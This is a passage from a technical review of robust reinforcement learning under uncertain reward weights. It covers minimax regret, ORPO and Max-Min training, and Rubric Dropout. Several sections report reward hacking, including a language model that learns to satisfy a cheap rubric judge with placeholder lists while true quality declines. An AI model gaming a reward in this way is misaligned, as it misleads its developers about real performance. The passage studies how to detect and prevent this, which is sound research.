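Training can also fail to find the best agent for a given weighting. In the flowchart study by Rombach and colleagues, the model trained on syntax-heavy weights did worse under those weights than the model trained on equal weights. An agent trained at a corner therefore gives only a lower bound on the best score there, and the tester should keep the older agents in the library.

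Errors in the component totals also affect the regret estimate. If the standard error on A's close calls is 0.5, as it was after 100 runs in the earlier example, A's regret relative to B at the worst corner is 0.20, with a standard error of at least 0.12. A large library also biases the estimate upward, because the agent with the highest estimated score is often one whose runs happened to go well. Re-estimating that agent's score from fresh runs removes this bias.

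### Computing the policies that could be best

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one weighting in the range. V*(w) depends only on these policies, so a library that contains all of them gives exact regrets. The library would not need B, because C outscores B everywhere in the ±20 percent range.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build the full set of nondominated policies, starting with the optimal policy for one arbitrary reward. Their algorithm considers each way of changing a policy's action in a single situation, and uses a linear program to look for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy already in the set. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The set is complete when no such change to any policy in it leads to a new addition.

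They ran this on random problems with 64 situations and varied the number of unknown reward parameters:

| Reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of situations mattered far less. With two features in the reward, increasing the number of situations from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to about 11.

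Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, made the computation much faster. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of the range, and together these regions cover the whole range. Their algorithm finds the borders of one region, identifies the policy on the other side of each border, and repeats this until it has covered every region. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. Their problems with 64 situations and four reward parameters had an average of 10,697 such policies, compared with 10 in Regan and Boutilier's, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to the number of policies.

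A small part of the set is often enough. In those same problems, an approximate version of Oh and Kim's method came within 1 percent of the true minimax regret in 33 seconds, using about 842 policies. If a library's best score is never more than ε below the true optimum for any weighting, the maximum regret computed from it is at most ε too low. Regan and Boutilier's 2011 algorithm tracks this error and always adds the optimal policy for the weighting where the library's best score is furthest below the optimum. After 500 policies, the error was well under 1 percent of its initial value.

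Alegre and colleagues use a similar method with trained agents, including neural networks. They check the weightings where the best policy in their library of policies changes, because a theorem guarantees that the library's shortfall is largest at one of these points. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, they solved the problem after training five policies. Libraries built by two other methods had not matched theirs after three times as many.

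*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) introduced one of those methods. That method always trains the next policy on the weighting where the library scores lowest. It can stall, because once the library contains the best policy for the harshest weighting, no further policy can raise the worst score. In the driving example, if C is the best possible agent at the harshest corner, the method could stop with C alone, even though A beats C by 0.48 at another corner. Alegre and colleagues saw this happen in a game where a submarine collects treasure. In a four-room grid world, however, the worst-case method had the better library for the first five policies before falling behind.

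The number of policies needed to cover a range of weights depends on how the reward components conflict. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) notes that when two components trade off at a constant rate, mixtures of two extreme policies cover every efficient compromise. If the trade-off curve bends, intermediate policies are also needed. For small problems, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* cites methods that find a good policy for every possible weighting, with the number of simulator queries growing only in proportion to the number of components.

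### Deploying more than one policy

A single agent can lower its maximum regret by randomising. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that hedging between possibilities generally requires a randomised policy. For example, a car that drives like A on 63 percent of trips and like C on the rest has a maximum regret of 0.18 among the four agents, compared with 0.28 for A alone and 0.48 for C alone.

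If the designer will learn the right weights before the system runs, it works better to prepare several policies and choose between them later. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the best set of k policies when a team has to validate each one or train staff to use it. The method covers uncertainty about both the environment's behaviour and the rewards. One of the paper's six kinds of test problem is machine maintenance with unknown labour and material costs, which is similar to a reward with unknown weights.

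The problem is provably NP-hard even for one policy, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An exact algorithm groups the possible environments and finds one policy for each group, discarding any grouping that cannot beat the best solution so far. With a five-minute limit, it proved its single-policy answer optimal in 9 of 13 cases, compared with 3 for an older exact method.

The second policy brought the largest improvement in every kind of problem. It eliminated regret in a power-management task and in a small grid world with hidden holes, and reduced it substantially in the others. In the driving example, A and C together also have no regret among the four agents, because one or the other is best under every weighting in the range. But this works only if someone chooses the weights before the car sets off. A designer who is still undecided has to pick one agent or randomise,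 and accept the resulting regret.

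## A full example with 1,000 sampled weightings in traffic and pandemic simulators

Liu and colleagues combined a worst-case calculation with random draws in a study published in April 2026. They trained agents to score well under the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. They then scored these agents and several others under 1,000 sampled weightings at each of several correlation levels. The main experiments use the merging-traffic and COVID simulators and compare five policies:

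| Policy | What its training aims for |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | Imitate ordinary behaviour: the human driving formula in traffic, a mix of real and invented government strategies for COVID |
| ORPO | Raise the proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy |
| Improved ORPO | The same, with a more accurate measure of closeness |
| Max-Min | Raise the score under the worst reward at correlation r |
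| Linear Max-Min | Raise the score under the worst weighting of the proxy's own components |

### How ORPO keeps an agent close to ordinary behaviour

ORPO stands for Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, a method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed along with their definition of reward hacking. A proxy tends to fail in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches, so ORPO charges the agent for going there. It maximises

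proxy score − λ × √χ²

The second term depends on occupancy, the discounted share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. The χ² divergence compares the agent's occupancy with the reference policy's:

χ² = Σ (agent's occupancy)² / (reference policy's occupancy) − 1

Suppose human drivers spend 1 percent of their time stopped on the ramp. An agent that also spends 1 percent there has a χ² of 0. At 10 percent its χ² is 0.8, and at 50 percent it is 24. If the reference policy never stops on the ramp, any time the agent spends there makes χ² infinite.

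λ sets the size of the penalty. Theory suggests λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference policy's visits and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The penalty can therefore be smaller when the proxy tracks the true reward closely.

Developers of language models usually penalise differences in a policy's actions instead of its occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the diabetes simulator to show why this can fail in longer tasks. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes much the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, a change that appears in the policy's occupancy.

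In their version of the merging simulator, ORPO reached a median true reward of about −1,150 over five training runs. That is better than the human-imitating policy's −2,280 and not far below the −930 of agents trained on the true reward. But the result depended on λ. With a quarter of the best value, the median fell to about −54,000, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

Nobody can compute occupancies exactly in a simulator with continuous speeds and positions, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, which is all χ² requires. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this in the diabetes simulator and found a good match.

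Liu and colleagues found that the original code trains the discriminator too little. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training, about the same as the loss of a network that cannot tell the two policies apart (2 ln 2, or 1.39). They raised the training to 200 passes over the data per round, which brought the loss below 0.2 and increased the total training time from 5 hours to 10. The improved ORPO in the table uses this longer schedule.

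### Training against the worst reward

Max-Min asks how badly the agent could do if the true reward were any function with correlation r to the proxy. Liu and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route to the same formula. Rescale the proxy reward so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's visits, and call the result P. Every reward R on the same scale with correlation r to the proxy then has the form

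R = r × P + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is any quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with P over those visits. The proxy fixes the first part, and an imaginary opponent chooses Z to hurt the agent as much as possible.

The opponent does this by making Z low wherever the agent goes more often than the reference policy. Let L be the ratio of the two occupancies. Over the reference policy's visits, L has a variance of exactly χ². Part of that variance goes along with the proxy, and the opponent cannot use it because Z has to be uncorrelated with P. If m is the agent's average of P, the unusable part is m². The lowest average of Z that the opponent can force on the agent is therefore −√(χ² − m²), which gives

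worst-case score = r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Max-Min maximises this score. The first term rewards the agent for scoring well on the proxy, discounted by how far the proxy can be trusted. The second penalises unusual behaviour that the proxy does not account for. For example, an agent with m = 2 and χ² = 5 has a worst-case score of −0.35 at r = 0.3 and +0.13 at r = 0.5. The reference policy scores 0 under every such reward, so at r = 0.5 this agent beats it under all of them.

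ORPO also has a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent beats the reference policy on the true reward whenever m is larger than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Squaring both sides and rearranging shows that Max-Min's worst-case score is positive in exactly the same cases, so the newer formula certifies no additional agents. The methods differ in how heavily they weight their penalties. With the proxy on the same scale, ORPO multiplies its penalty by √(1 − r²) and Max-Min by √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.9 these factors are 0.44 and 0.48, but at r = 0.3 they are 0.95 and 3.18.

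An opponent that can pick any reward function may pick an absurd one. Linear Max-Min restricts the opponent to weighted sums of components that the designer has listed, with no negative weights. In these experiments, the listed components are those of the proxy reward. In each round of training, the program finds the weighting under which the current agent does worst, subject to the same correlation r, and trains the agent to do better under that weighting.

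### The sampled test

The test begins after training has finished, and the policies stay fixed throughout.

1. Draw each weight independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the correlation between the resulting reward and the proxy over recorded runs of the reference policy. Keep the draw if the correlation equals r.
3. Repeat until there are 1,000 weightings for that value of r.
4. Score every policy under each weighting, and report the mean and the variation of its scores.

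The weights apply to the components of the true reward, including those not used in training. The traffic weightings therefore cover commute time instead of speed, and the COVID weightings add political cost. Liu and colleagues meant this to imitate real use, where people may care about things the designer left out.

Liu and colleagues check the correlation on 200 runs in the traffic simulator and 20 in the COVID simulator. A continuous random draw almost never has a correlation of exactly 0.3, so the second step needs some tolerance, which the description of the procedure does not give. They leave the scores in raw units, unlike the worst-case scores, to keep them comparable with the original true reward.

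### Averages and variation over the draws

Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlations in both simulators. Linear Max-Min did best at or near the correlations used in its training, which were 0.3 in traffic and 0.7 for COVID. Its best results were around 0.3 in traffic and between 0.7 and 0.9 for COVID.

The reference policy had the lowest average score at every correlation in both simulators. Its scores varied little in traffic, but in the COVID simulator they varied more than any other policy's. Improved ORPO's scores varied less than ORPO's in both simulators. Its average was also higher than ORPO's at nearly every correlation for COVID, but in traffic only at correlations of about 0.7 and 0.9. As the correlation fell, the policies' averages moved closer together and their scores varied more.

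The tomato gridworld needed a different procedure because its reward does not break down neatly into components. In this small simulator, a robot waters tomato plants, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. Liu and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of the reference policy and added random noise to the proxy reward for every situation and action in them. The noise had a mean of zero and a variance between 0.001 and 1. They kept 20 of the resulting rewards that met the correlation condition. When an agent reached a situation that was not in the recorded runs, they scored it with the unmodified proxy.

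Max-Min again had the highest average at every correlation, and improved ORPO was always below ORPO. Twenty draws are few for noise this large, which can have a standard deviation 20 times the proxy's own. Max-Min's lead is a little surprising, because noise with a mean of zero should leave the average reward close to the proxy, and ORPO has the higher proxy score (6.83 against 4.68 for Max-Min). Either the correlation filter or chance shifted the average. The fallback to the proxy also makes the test lenient in the places where reward hacking tends to happen, although the agents spent very little time in them.

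### When the true reward picks a different winner

Max-Min scores better on average, but not in traffic under the reward that the researchers call "true". The next table gives the scores under that reward alongside three worst-case scores, all on scales where the reference policy scores 0.

| | True reward | Worst reward of any form | Worst weighting, proxy's components | Worst weighting, true reward's components |
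|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic** | | | | |
| ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Improved ORPO | 10.26 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Max-Min | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Linear Max-Min | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| **COVID** | | | | |
| ORPO | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Improved ORPO | 1.18 | −4,460,000 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | 1.25 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 3.65 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

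In traffic, ORPO earns more true reward than Max-Min, 16.91 against 12.70, although Max-Min does better on average over the sampled weightings. An agent's score is a weighted sum, so this can only happen if the true weights differ from the typical draw in a way that favors ORPO. The low weight on headway is a likely reason. In the true reward, headway has a tenth of the weight of commute time, but before filtering, the ratio is that low in only 5 percent of uniform draws.

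How the researchers tuned the methods may also contribute. Liu and colleagues report using the ORPO setting that gives the best true reward, which a designer could not identify in practice. They chose Max-Min's r by its worst-case score. Each method therefore does well on the measure used to tune it.

The same reversal appears when a language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns to answer prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. ORPO gained more on the true reward (8.30, compared with 5.38 for Max-Min), but Max-Min had the better worst-case score (−0.10, compared with −1.84 for ORPO). Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five small reward models, a common defence against reward hacking. In raw units, averaging raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while Max-Min reached 16.32 and ORPO 16.51.

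The COVID results show no reversal. ORPO scores below the reference policy on the true reward, so it counts as reward hacking. Linear Max-Min has the highest true reward by a wide margin.

Liu and colleagues report in their conference abstract that their methods consistently beat ORPO in worst-case returns, and the table supports this. But a negative entry means that some reward in the range ranks the agent below the reference policy. Every entry in the column for rewards of any form is negative, so neither method's guarantee of beating the reference policy applies to any of these agents. Linear Max-Min beats the reference policy under every weighting of the proxy's components, with worst scores of 0.20 and 0.65, but not under every weighting of the true reward's components. Max-Min's worst scores are the same to two decimal places for both sets of weightings.

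The very large numbers in the second column exclude steps that the discriminator classifies as never occurring under the reference policy, because the opponent could make the reward there arbitrarily low. In traffic, ORPO spent 0.04 percent of its time on such steps, and the two Max-Min agents spent none.

The tomato gridworld has few enough situations for the researchers to count unseen steps directly. When those steps are excluded, improved ORPO has the best worst-case score, −1.09 against −1.37 for Max-Min. Liu and colleagues still consider Max-Min more robust because it spends only about a third as much time on unseen steps. By their figures, that advantage outweighs Max-Min's lower score only if an unseen step can carry a penalty of more than about 13,500 standard deviations of the ordinary reward.

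Liu and colleagues say the opponent's chosen weights should show the designer which reward component leaves the agent most exposed. In traffic, it is unclear which component that is. For the finished agents, the largest weight is usually on headway, and Liu and colleagues take this to mean that headway is the component most open to exploitation. During Linear Max-Min's training, however, the weight on headway fell to nearly zero and acceleration dominated, which they take as a sign that headway does little harm.

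A change of coordinates may explain the conflict. The algorithm converts the reward components into uncorrelated mixtures before it looks for the worst weights. Most of the published weight vectors have a length close to 1, as weights on those mixtures should. If nobody converted them back, the third number is not simply the weight on headway, and a designer would need to convert the weights to the original components before using the diagnosis.

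### How the result depends on the correlation used in training

Max-Min needs a value of r before training starts. Liu and colleagues trained an agent at each of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score. For three of the traffic agents they also published the worst-case scores at other correlations:

| Trained at | Scored at r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
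|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | −2,795 | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| r = 0.5 | −77,100 | −19,500 | −6,168 | −1,350 |
| r = 0.9 | −301,000 | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

Scores improve from left to right because a higher correlation leaves the opponent fewer rewards to choose from. They get much worse from top to bottom. Liu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since a low r in training makes the agent too cautious and a high r makes it rely too much on the proxy.

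The trade-off cannot be the whole explanation, because training at r = 0.9 did not find the best agent for its own objective. That agent should have the best possible worst-case score at r = 0.9, but it scores −9,330 there, while the agent trained at 0.3 scores −22. The tomato gridworld has the same problem. At r = 0.9, the agent trained at that level scores −5.49 and the one trained at 0.4 scores −0.05.

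The sizes of the traffic scores are also doubtful. For a fixed agent, the worst-case formula has only two unknowns, m and √(χ² − m²). In the tomato gridworld, values of 0.8 and 1.75 reproduce all four published scores of the agent trained at 0.4 to within 0.1. In traffic, no pair of values comes close to reproducing the first row of the table. The most likely cause is error in the estimated occupancies, because the formula squares a ratio that becomes very large where the reference policy rarely goes. The traffic scores are more reliable as a rough ranking of the agents than as measurements.

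The full grid of training runs shows how much the choice of r matters for the true reward. Liu and colleagues list the scores without counting how many agents beat the reference policy, but the count is easy to make:

| Simulator | Training values of r at which Max-Min beats the reference policy | ORPO, at matching penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 of 9 (0.3 and 0.4) | 7 of 9 |
| COVID | 3 of 9 (0.7 to 0.9) | 2 of 9 |
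| Diabetes | 3 of 9 (0.7 to 0.9) | 6 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 5 of 9 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0 of 9 |

For most values of r in the first three simulators, the method designed to prevent reward hacking produced an agent that did worse than the reference policy on the true reward. No value worked in all four simulators. A moderate value, 0.4, worked in the traffic and tomato simulators but failed in the COVID and diabetes ones.

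The ORPO column is less informative because the nine values of r give a narrow range of penalties, and Liu and colleagues note that ORPO would normally need a wider search. The tomato entry also conflicts with earlier results. At λ = 0.05, Liu and colleagues report a true reward of 0.46 for ORPO, while Laidlaw and colleagues reported a median of 7.99.

Picking r by the worst-case score has an obvious weakness. The score tends to rise with r even when the agent is no better, so the rule leans towards high values. It still worked well here. In all four simulators, the value that Liu and colleagues selected gave the best or second-best true reward of the nine, without anyone consulting the true reward. The largest loss was in the diabetes simulator, where they chose 0.9 and got a true reward of −48,200, while 0.8 would have given −33,300. (The tomato choice did not follow the plain worst-case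 score, which favours 0.2. The agent trained at 0.4 spends far less time on unseen steps.)

### What the 1,000 draws cover

None of the following objections comes from Liu and colleagues. They follow from arithmetic on the published design.

An agent's mean score over many draws equals its score under the average weighting, so each point on the curves of averages shows the agent's score for a single hypothetical designer with that weighting. Before filtering, this designer gives every component a weight of 0.5. Filtering shifts these weights by an amount that depends on r and on how much each component varies under the reference policy.

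In the COVID simulator, the designers' weights are far from equal. They weighted infections 100 times as much as low restriction levels and 1,000 times as much as smooth changes. If each weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first ratio is at least that high in 1 of 200 draws, and both ratios are in about 1 of 300,000.

The filter may not fix this, because a component that hardly varies under the reference policy can still get a large weight, as close calls could in the driving example. The COVID averages may therefore mostly reflect the preferences of designers who care about restriction levels nearly as much as about infections. That could be reasonable to test, but a designer who meant a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 would learn more from draws centred on the written weights.

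In the traffic simulator, the three reward weights have only two independent ratios, and fixing the correlation at r leaves one free. All the draws for a given r therefore lie on a curve of possible trade-offs, and a few dozen evenly spaced points would cover it about as well as 1,000 random draws. The COVID simulator has four weights, so its draws cover a surface.

The overall size of the weights adds variation unrelated to trade-offs. Because the scores stay in raw units, three weights of 0.9 give scores nine times as large as three weights of 0.1, so the reported variation mixes the effect of size with the effect of different priorities. Rescaling each sampled set of weights to a common size before scoring would remove the effect of size.

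The published curves also do not show how often Max-Min beats ORPO. Liu and colleagues could have counted the wins, since they scored every policy under the same weightings.

A designer outside the laboratory also could not run the test in this form, because it requires the components of the true reward. Someone who knew that political cost mattered would have put it in the proxy. Linear Max-Min's results show that the components make a real difference. A tester would have to guess what the designer left out, and the quality of the test would depend on those guesses.

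### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Liu and colleagues treat how to choose the reward components as an open problem. The diabetes simulator offers many measures of health, and they lacked the medical knowledge to tell which combination a clinician would want, so they left Linear Max-Min and the sampled weightings out of that experiment. They warn that a proxy built from arbitrary components could have little or no correlation with the true reward, and then even a robust agent would perform poorly.

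The paper also acknowledges that in the COVID and diabetes simulators, the discriminator never flagged a step as new to the reference policy, for any agent. It suggests that the discriminator may have had too little training or may be unable to detect rare events, so the worst-case scores there may miss the behaviour that matters most. More training did not help much in those two simulators, and for diabetes even the shortened schedule raised the total time from about 7 hours to 37.

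Linear Max-Min addresses the objection that preparing for the worst reward makes an agent too timid by ruling out rewards that no designer would write. This is a good answer when the list of reward components is right. The method requires a matrix of how the components vary together, and the time to process it grows with the cube of the number of components. An approximation that drops the directions in which the components vary least would be faster, but the worst weighting can depend on those directions. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would remove the need for a list, but then the worst reward would probably have no exact formula, and the program would have to train the agent and its opponent in turn.

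When r is unknown, they propose applying minimax regret to the correlation. An agent's regret at each r would be the gap between its worst-case score and the best worst-case score any agent achieves at that r. Among the three traffic agents with published scores, the one trained at 0.3 would be chosen, with zero regret, because it has the best score at every correlation. A full version would need good agents at many values of r, and finding them would probably be the hard part, since the training runs at 0.5 and 0.9 failed.

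## What to do when an agent fails: training under varied weights

A failed test gives the designer a specific question to answer. For example, agent A may lose its lead over B once the weight on close calls passes 0.3, with the other weights at their nominal values. The easiest response is to ask the designer, or the passengers, whether avoiding one close call is worth 0.3 units of progress. It is best not to tell them which agent the answer favours. If everyone says it is worth less, the range of tested weights was too wide and A can stay.

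If the third weight should be 0.4, the nominal value was wrong, and correcting it may not require training a new agent. Under weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, agent C, which was trained on A's worst corner, already scores highest at 6.2, compared with 6.1 for B and 5.6 for A. Retraining on the corrected weights might produce a better agent, or a worse one if training goes wrong.

Sometimes no single weight will work for a reward component. If some passengers take "close call" to mean one with a pedestrian and others take it to mean one with a parked car, they will disagree about the weight however long they discuss it. The designer can then split the component in two or add a missing one.

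In the remaining cases, the weights stay unsettled because users differ, prices change or the designers can't agree. One agent then has to serve a range of weightings, and the designers may want to train it for that.

### Why averaging over random weights is not enough

If an agent cannot observe the current weights, drawing new ones at every training step amounts to training it on the mean weights with added noise, because its average score over the draws equals its score under the mean weights. If the draws centre on the nominal weights and A is the best agent under those, perfect training would produce A again.

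To get a different agent, the designer has to change something else. Training can count bad draws more heavily than good ones, as Max-Min did in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The agent can learn the weights before it acts and plan accordingly. The noise from the changing weights may also lead imperfect training to a better agent, which seems to be how randomly dropping parts of a reward works.

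### Dropping rubric items at random

Developers often train language models with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Some criteria are easy to meet without writing a better answer. For example, a medical rubric for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury.

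Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured what happens when a model trains on such rubrics for a long time. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts whose rubrics average about 30 criteria, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, which makes it too expensive to use at every step.

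Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it could not explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

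Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step and keeps at least three. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same shortened rubric, so their rewards stay comparable. The next table gives the results for the medical model and a similar one trained on science questions. "Late score" is the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600, and "overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. All figures are percentages.

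| | Peak score | Late score | Overclaimed | Training reward, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical** | | | | |
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| **Science** | | | | |
| No dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| About 30% dropped | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| About 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

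Dropout lowered training reward under the full rubric by at most 0.4 points in medicine and raised it in science, though Yang and colleagues measured this only on training prompts. Dropout slowed the decline in science, but the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A designer who can run the stronger judge every 20 steps would do better to stop training at the peak, since even the model without dropout scored higher at its peak than the dropout models did later.

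Dropping 60 percent of the criteria lowered the medical late score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Another method deliberately gives more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's responses differ most. It scored 27.0, the lowest of any medical run at this size.

Dropout hardly changes the average reward, but it may help because it gives training a steadier signal from responses that are better in many ways than from those that exploit one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Suppose two responses each score 4 points above their group's average, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion is dropped half the time, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is 4 on half the steps and 0 on the rest, so its standard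 deviation is 2. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and disappears on only one step in 16.

Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter medical model had a late score of 23.2 without dropout. With half the criteria dropped, its late score was 26.2 in one run, a gain of 3 points, but 23.1 in a repeat. The larger science model's gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance, but they also come from single runs.

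### Why robustness often equals a penalty

For a given percentage band, an agent's lowest score is its nominal score minus a penalty that depends only on its own component totals. Maximising the worst case is therefore the same as training on the nominal reward with that penalty subtracted, so it often doesn't need an opponent who picks a new reward at every step.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove a general version. Suppose an opponent can change the reward of every action in a situation, as long as the list of changes, taken as a vector, has length at most α. The opponent does the most damage by lowering each action's reward in proportion to how often the agent takes it. The agent's expected reward then falls by

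α × √( Σ π(a)² )

where π(a) is the probability of action a. The square root is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that splits evenly between two. If the two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, always taking the better one guarantees 0.9 when α is 0.1, and splitting guarantees only 0.83. When α is 1, the guarantees are 0 and 0.19, so splitting is better.

The penalty also saves a lot of computation. On a 5-by-5 grid where both the reward and the environment's behaviour were uncertain, Derman and colleagues used penalties to calculate a policy's worst-case value in 0.02 seconds. Solving for the opponent's choice at every step took 54.8 seconds and gave the same value.

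Many training algorithms already include something similar, a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent's score plus this bonus equals, up to a constant, its worst score over a set of nearby rewards. One of their examples has two actions worth 2 and 1. Let the opponent choose any rewards r₁ and r₂ that satisfy

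exp(2 − r₁) + exp(1 − r₂) ≤ 2

The original rewards only just meet this condition. An agent that always takes the first action can score as little as 1.31. An agent trained with the entropy bonus takes that action 73 percent of the time and scores at least 1.62. Under the original rewards, it scores 1.73 instead of 2, so its minimum score is 0.31 higher but its score under the original rewards is 0.27 lower.

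The set can include changes of weight. For example, Eysenbach and Levine halve the weight on a penalty for departing from a preferred action, and the new reward stays in the set if the budget is large enough and the preferred action doesn't move too far. But the set depends on the agent's behaviour and need not match the weightings a designer would accept. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards, some training reward makes the entropy method find a robust policy, but constructing that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

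### When the reward changes everywhere at once

The opponent in Derman and colleagues' result has a separate budget for each situation, so it can make all of them bad at once, which can make an agent too cautious. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, give the opponent one budget for the whole reward function. The penalty then depends on the agent's occupancy, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. In the worst case, the opponent lowers rewards most where occupancy is highest, so an agent that spreads its time more widely loses less.

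Gadot and colleagues tested this in a small problem by drawing 1,000 rewards from a distribution unknown to the agent, with correlated errors. The single-budget agent had a better average over its worst 5 percent of draws than one trained with separate budgets, and its results depended less on the size of the budget. In two simulated control tasks, they added a zone where the agent loses points and changed its extent after training. When the zone changed a lot, their agent beat both an ordinary agent and one trained on randomly varied rewards, even though that last agent had seen several versions of the zone. They report that their agent also did better than the ordinary one under the original reward, which they attribute to the general benefits of such penalties.

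Even a single budget allows many rewards that no change of weights could produce, so if only the weights are in doubt, the penalty should apply to the component totals. Applying it to the raw totals mostly penalizes A for making progress, because progress is A's largest total. Measuring the totals relative to the reference policy avoids this. When the weights vary by ±20 percent, A's worst-case lead over the reference policy is 2.2 − 1.16 = 1.04, and B's is 1.7 − 0.54 = 1.16. A designer training for the best worst-case lead would prefer B, although it scores 0.5 points lower than A at the nominal weights.

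### Removing changes that don't affect the ranking

Some changes to a reward, such as potential-based shaping, shift every agent's score equally. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping*, published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues remove such changes during training. A small neural network learns the shaping part of the reward, the program subtracts it, and ordinary training continues with an entropy bonus or a similar penalty. In a small grid world with an explicit opponent, the standard method used a significant share of the opponent's updates on changes that did not affect the agents' ranking. Removing these changes clearly raised the worst-case score.

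For four simulated walking robots, they also corrupted the training reward. Whenever a step earned zero or less, they added a random bonus, averaging 3 points in the results below, so that moving backwards could pay. They then scored the finished agents on the original reward. For Reacher, the simulated arm, they trained on the normal reward and moved the target during the test. These are the average scores with the entropy bonus:

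| | Normal reward, standard | Normal reward, shaping removed | Changed reward, standard | Changed reward, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 446 |
| Reacher | −5.98 | −4.88 | −6.05 | −5.85 |

Hopper benefited most. Walker2d and HalfCheetah failed with both methods, and the difference for Reacher under the changed reward is well within the margin of error. Of the five tasks, only Reacher tests a finished agent under a changed reward; the other four test whether an agent can learn from a faulty reward.

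Compared with the standard robust method, the average score under the normal reward over eight tasks was 17.6 percent higher with the entropy bonus and 39 percent higher with the other penalty. In theory, subtracting a shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged, so these gains probably come from easier learning within a limited number of steps. Training took roughly 10 to 25 percent longer. Both this method and the standard one include a robustness penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how that penalty itself affects the score.

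### Planning again when the weights change

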